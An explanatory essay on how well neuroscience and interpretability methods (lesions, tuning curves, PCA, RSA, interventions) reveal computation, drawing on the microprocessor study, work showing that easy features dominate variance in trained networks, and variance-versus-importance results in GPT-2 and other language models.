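Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. The simulation included all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, each of which is either on or off. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours, although the simulation was too slow for actual play and covered only the games' startup.

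Engineers explain the chip in levels. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes a number in one of its internal stores, called registers, or exchanges data with the outside. An arithmetic unit does the additions. It is made of one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates of a few transistors each. A successful analysis should bring us closer to this account.

In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. These 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, although a neuroscientist might be tempted to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" because only that game stopped without them.

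The researchers made tuning curves by counting each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and plotting the spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong, simple tuning. None of the five examples they show has a direct role in setting brightness, and the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

Jonas and Kording analysed the activity of all the chip's transistors together as it ran Space Invaders. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activity as a sum of a few patterns without negative values. They kept six components, the number that gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 known signals in the chip. Two components followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

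These findings are correct, and the signals are essential to the chip. But the clock ticks the same way whatever the chip is calculating, so finding it doesn't help us distinguish an addition from a comparison. The researchers could name the components only because they already had the list of 25 signals. They suggest that the method did poorly because the recordings covered a narrow range of activity, and because the method can find only linear structure and ignores the chip's hierarchy.

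Analyzing whole regions of the chip worked no better. The average activity of a region had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the calculation. Another method, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's, correctly detected the registers' influence on the accumulator, where the chip keeps results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

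### Is a processor a fair test?

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between the chip and the brain "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the chip, whereas evolution shaped the brain. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and in a brain "the software is the hardware". Much of this description of brains also fits trained networks, since nobody sets their weights by hand and the weights contain what the network has learned.

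Donkey Kong is a program stored outside the processor, so a recording of the processor leaves out most of what distinguishes it from other games. A trained network has no separate program, so a lesion that harms only one of its tasks may tell us more than a processor lesion that harms only one game. Driscoll and colleagues' lesions, for example, mostly affected tasks that shared a dynamical motif.

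Redundancy makes the methods less reliable, because removing an important part may have no visible effect if a spare circuit takes over. Jonas and Kording point out that the chip should be the easier case, because it is small, deterministic, and has only one type of transistor.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, repeated the lesion experiment on a neural network. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a 19-neuron network that played Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 and all its connections hardly changed the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion.

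Neuron 0 selects "no action". One input excites it, and an inhibitory connection to itself keeps it quiet. Without this inhibition the network stops acting, but play recovers if we also cut the exciting input. Fakhar and Hilgetag found this by lesioning many combinations of parts and averaging each part's effect on the score. The averages ranked neuron 0 as the most important but didn't show why, so the researchers had to follow the activity of a few neurons to find out. So single lesions can mislead in a tiny evolved network too.

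Lesioning whole directions in state space can reveal structure that lesioning single units misses. Driscoll and colleagues had found that networks with the tanh activation function had no separate groups of units for different tasks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) found separate subspaces in such networks. Disrupting one subspace impaired one computation and spared another, and disrupting a different subspace did the reverse. Lesions of single units did not reveal this separation. Jonas and Kording lesioned only single transistors, so we can't tell from their study how well lesioning directions would have worked on the chip.

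Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that trained networks are a fairer test of these methods than a microprocessor, partly because we don't know the answer beforehand. A researcher who knows the answer may credit the method with finding it. Lindsay would judge a method by whether the hypotheses it suggests survive new experiments. Fixed-point analysis passed this kind of test when it led researchers to discover how a sentiment network handles "not". The microprocessor study is therefore strong evidence that these methods can produce true findings that explain little, but weak evidence about how often this happens in trained networks.

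### Two features learned equally well

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a related problem in networks they had trained to compute functions they chose. In the basic experiment, a four-layer network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and gave two outputs. The easy output was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The other 27 inputs were irrelevant.

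The two features were independent of each other, and the network got both right on all the test examples. It also computed both answers in the same way, each from a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. We might therefore expect the two features to be about equally prominent in that layer.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, measured prominence by predicting every unit's activity from the value of one feature and calculating how much of the layer's total variance this explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard feature about 5%. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one.

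The small signal was just as important to the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the predicted states with a feature present and absent, then added it to or subtracted it from the network's activity. This could flip the network's answer for that feature on every test input without changing the other answer. The hard feature required a smaller change, so an analyst who equated variance with importance would have been wrong about which feature was easier to disturb.

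### Why the hard feature explains less variance

The easy feature explained more variance than the hard one partly because the network learned it first. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the variance it explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

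The other cause is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, one network might compute exclusive-or, the two-input version of the hard feature, with units for "A or B" and "A and B", subtracting the second from the first. Another might use units for "A without B" and "B without A" and add them.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | exclusive-or |
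|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first network has the same state for (1,0) and (0,1), while the second has the same state for (0,0) and (1,1). Each loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no function, linear or otherwise, can turn the states of one into the states of the other. In both networks, exclusive-or explains only a third of the variance of the two units that compute it. The rest comes from differences between inputs with the same exclusive-or value. By contrast, a feature that a unit copies explains all of that unit's variance.

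Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by also predicting the activity from all the possible patterns of the hard feature's inputs, which captures the activity explained by any function of those inputs. The gap remained large when the network had learned both features together. It disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more of the activity. The two causes together therefore account for most of the bias, but this test requires knowing which inputs matter.

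Other factors that have little to do with a feature's role also affected how much variance it explained. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output tended to explain more.

Some networks were exceptions. Fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature when trained with Adam, a common optimiser, and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training. One type of image network gave more variance to shape than to colour, although it learned colour first. So an analyst can't correct for the bias by assuming that hard features always have small signals.

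### What this does to PCA, regression and RSA

PCA ranks directions by variance, so the first two components separated the trained network's states into two clusters by the easy feature and showed almost nothing of the hard one. With only those two components, the network still got every easy answer right but was at chance on the hard ones, and it needed at least four components to do better than chance on them. Training on more easy features pushed the hard feature into later components.

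The same thing happens in the table if we add a unit to each network that is 0 or 2 depending on an unrelated easy feature. The easy feature then explains 73% of the variance and exclusive-or explains 9%. In the first network, exclusive-or is the last of the three principal components, so a plot of the first two would not show it, even though they explain 91% of the variance.

RSA compares the distances between states. With Euclidean distances and an ordinary correlation over all eight inputs, each of these networks is more similar to a network that computes only the easy feature (0.90) than to the other (0.68), although the two give the same two answers on every input. If we remove the easy unit from both, their similarity falls to −0.79.

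The trained networks behaved in much the same way. Networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard task did not look especially similar to one another. In one comparison, Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained on several hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on several easy tasks with the same inputs. Measuring distance by angle gave a similar pattern.

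Researchers often compare a network with a brain by using regression to predict the brain's activity from the network's, then reporting how much variance they can explain. If easy features account for most of the variance in both systems, a network that lacks the hard ones can still score well. Researchers often estimate the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, from how well one person's activity predicts another's. But if two people compute a hard feature in different ways, one person's activity for that feature would not predict the other's. That activity would count as noise, and a model could reach the ceiling without computing the feature.

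Sparse autoencoders may also miss features with little variance, because their training penalizes squared error in the reconstructed activity. Leaving out such a feature adds little to that error.

### How free is the hidden layer?

The toy networks raise the question of how much the internal states of two networks can differ when their outputs are the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) answers it for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. As with word vectors, we can multiply the hidden states by an invertible matrix and multiply the next weights by its inverse. This can change the distances between the hidden states, but it doesn't change the output.

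Braun and colleagues worked out the full set of solutions and found that the hidden states can take almost any arrangement. In one example, they chose weights that solved a task about a hierarchy of items but arranged the items' hidden states in the shape of an elephant. A similarity analysis of that layer would find a lot of structure, none of it related to the hierarchy.

But they also proved that the training data completely determine the dot products between hidden states in the solutions with the smallest total squared weights. Networks that must work well despite noise in their weights also have to arrange their hidden states in a way specific to the task. Requiring them to tolerate noisy inputs or do well on new data doesn't have this effect.

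Training often penalises large weights, which gives us some reason to expect the geometry of real networks to reflect their tasks. This may help explain why separately trained networks often resemble each other. Penalising large weights doesn't remove the bias towards easy features, which generally persisted when Lampinen and colleagues used such penalties.

### Variance in language models

The experiments with easy and hard features used small networks and artificial tasks, but variance can also be a poor guide to what a language model's computation uses. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) tested this using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. In the final layer of the smallest GPT-2, two of 768 directions held 90% of the variance, yet removing the variation along them did not worsen perplexity. Keeping only the first 32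 principal components, which held about 99% of the variance, raised perplexity from 29 to 269.

Quemy also moved the state by the same small distance along different directions and measured the change in the model's predictions. The average change was 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the predictions. A large variation in the state can have no effect on the predictions if the model's later steps cancel it. For instance, adding the same amount to every token's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

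*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a similar concentration of variance earlier in GPT-2 and suggests that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. This is sensible, but the paper also says that sensitivity is about the same in every dimension, which would make importance just as concentrated as variance. The large differences in sensitivity that Quemy reports explain the results better.

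Variance is misleading only in some layers. In the final layers of Pythia-70m and several Qwen models, Quemy found that the directions with the most variance were about as useful for prediction as those chosen by their effect on the token scores. The extreme concentration of variance in the Qwen models was in their middle layers. Quemy found no such concentration in Pythia-70m, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that one component held about 93% of the variance in several middle layers of the larger Pythia-160M. In untrained versions of that network, the figure was 4–5%, so training produces the concentration.

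The number of directions that matter depends on what we want to preserve. All six of Quemy's models needed 70–90% of their dimensions to keep perplexity within 5% of normal, but six coordinates were enough to estimate a model's uncertainty about the next token. A two-dimensional plot may therefore describe one variable well but describe the model's predictions as a whole very poorly.

### Computing on encrypted data

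In all these examples, a suitable weighted sum could still recover the variable. Lampinen and colleagues show that computation doesn't require the variable to be recoverable in this way. Their example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them.

A simplified version of a method that Marten van Dijk, Craig Gentry and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this works. Choose a secret odd number p, and encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, as

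c = m + 2r + p·q

where r is a small random number and q a large one. To decrypt c, divide it by p and look at the remainder. The bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even.

Let p, the secret number, be 101. We might encrypt a 1 as 1 + 2·3 + 101·57 = 5,764 and another 1 as 1 + 2·2 + 101·83 = 8,388. Their sum is 14,152, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 101. Twelve is even, so the sum decrypts to 0, the exclusive-or of 1 and 1. Their product is 48,348,432, which leaves a remainder of 35. This is odd, so the product decrypts to 1, the value of "1 and 1". Someone who doesn't know p can do both operations, and these operations, together with the constant 1, are enough to build any logic circuit.

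Because q is random, two encryptions of the same bit are usually far apart, and the distances between encrypted states mostly reflect q. Anyone could guess the secret here because the numbers are so small. Real schemes use far longer numbers, and an analyst who applied PCA, RSA or a linear probe without knowing the secret would find nothing about the bits, even though every step of the calculation depends on them.

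This refutes the idea that a system must keep the variables it uses in a readable form, but it isn't evidence that trained networks hide their variables this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that the method is too slow for many practical purposes, and the need for efficiency may push brains and networks towards simpler codes. A language model also reads and writes ordinary text, so it would have to encrypt and decrypt that text itself. The key would then be somewhere in its weights, where a researcher could in principle find it.

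Whether information is readable also depends on the system reading it. *Use and usability* (2026) notes that researchers often treat information as usable if a linear readout can recover it. This criterion may be too strict, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or too lenient, because a neuron in the brain typically connects to only a few others. *Representation with a capital 'R'* makes a similar criticism of RSA and proposes explicitly modeling how the rest of the system reads the activity.

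### Decode, then intervene

People usually defend representational analysis by requiring more evidence. Lampinen and colleagues adopt the view that a pattern of activity represents a variable if we can reliably decode the variable from it and if changing the pattern changes behaviour as expected. Their easy and hard features both meet these conditions, as does the character count in Haiku.

This standard excludes information that is present but unused. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a picture's category can be decoded from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. The transistors tuned to brightness would also fail, because forcing one on would not brighten the pixel as its tuning curve suggests. Variance is also much less of a problem under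 this standard for any variable we have thought to test, because we can measure the effect of a small signal directly.

But the microprocessor's clock would pass this standard. We can decode it, and if we stopped it the chip would halt, as expected. The read-write signal would pass too, since reversing it would make the chip write where it should read. Both are correctly classed as signals the chip uses, but we still would not know how the chip adds two numbers.

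#### Variables nobody thought to test

Researchers usually choose what to alter by looking at a plot, a regression or a set of clusters. If these show only the easy feature, researchers will alter it, confirm that it matters and see no sign of the hard one. A strong intervention can make this worse by overriding other features that normally contribute to the same behaviour, so the altered feature looks like the only cause.

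Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known features explain. This is simple in the network with two answers, where flipping the easy feature leaves the hard answers unchanged, so something else must produce them. Nobody can list everything a language model does, but we can keep only the activity we have explained, replace the rest with its average, and see what the model can no longer do. This would at least show that something is missing, as it did when Quemy kept 99% of GPT-2's variance.

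#### New inputs

An explanation of a model can be accurate on familiar inputs and fail on others. Lampinen and colleagues describe work by Dan Friedman and colleagues, who simplified transformers by keeping only the leading principal components of the queries and keys in their attention heads. The simplified models were accurate on data like those used in training but did worse than the originals on harder test sets. This may be because the harder cases depend on complex features with little variance, which the simplification removed.

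Interventions on ordinary inputs would not reveal this, because the missing features make little difference on those inputs. Researchers would need to predict the results of the same interventions on harder inputs and then run them. Even then, they would test only the kinds of difficulty they had thought of.

#### How the weights produce the transformation

An intervention can show that the network uses a variable without showing how the network computes it. Both exclusive-or networks in the table pass the standard, so we again have to disturb the intermediate steps to tell them apart.

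Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. The size of an effect is a poor guide to a component's role because the rest of the system also responds to the change. When researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region stops the birds from singing properly, but their song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state what operation they think a component performs, and to predict where and when a disturbance will have effects and which quantities will stay the same.

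We also need to know how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give several examples, including an area of the mouse brain that prepares movements and has a copy in each hemisphere. When researchers briefly silenced one copy, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the time the mouse had to move. Either copy can therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other. Decoding the plan from both sides would not have revealed this, nor would silencing one side and looking only at the mouse's behaviour.

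In an artificial network, researchers can also check a proposed step against the weights, as they did with Haiku's boundary heads.
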